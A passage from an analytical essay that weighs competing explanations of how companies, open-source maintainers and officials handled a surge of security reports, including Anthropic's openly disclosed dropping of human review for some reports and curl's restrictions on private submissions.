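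The same companies also fit the third view, that incentives matter more than attention. Their customers may leave if a product is unsafe, while open-source volunteers fix software for people who pay nothing. Glasswing isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart, because the companies had both better organization and stronger reasons to act. The third view also accounts for disagreements that more reviewers wouldn't settle. A researcher and a maintainer can agree that an input makes a program run slowly and still disagree about whether that is a security flaw. Górny says it depends on how people use the software, which a volunteer often can't know.

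The fourth view, that people will stop checking, gets mixed support. Anthropic dropped human review for some reports, but it said so openly and projects chose to join. Officials in Germany and Japan dismissed some consultation responses in batches, which nearly fits the view, except that they rejected the responses instead of approving them. Elsewhere, people under pressure often reduced the number of submissions through fees, blocked addresses or, at curl, restrictions on private reports. Approval without real checking is easiest to hide inside organizations that test their own patches, and public counts of flaws and fixes don't show how carefully anyone at Microsoft or a bank checked each one.
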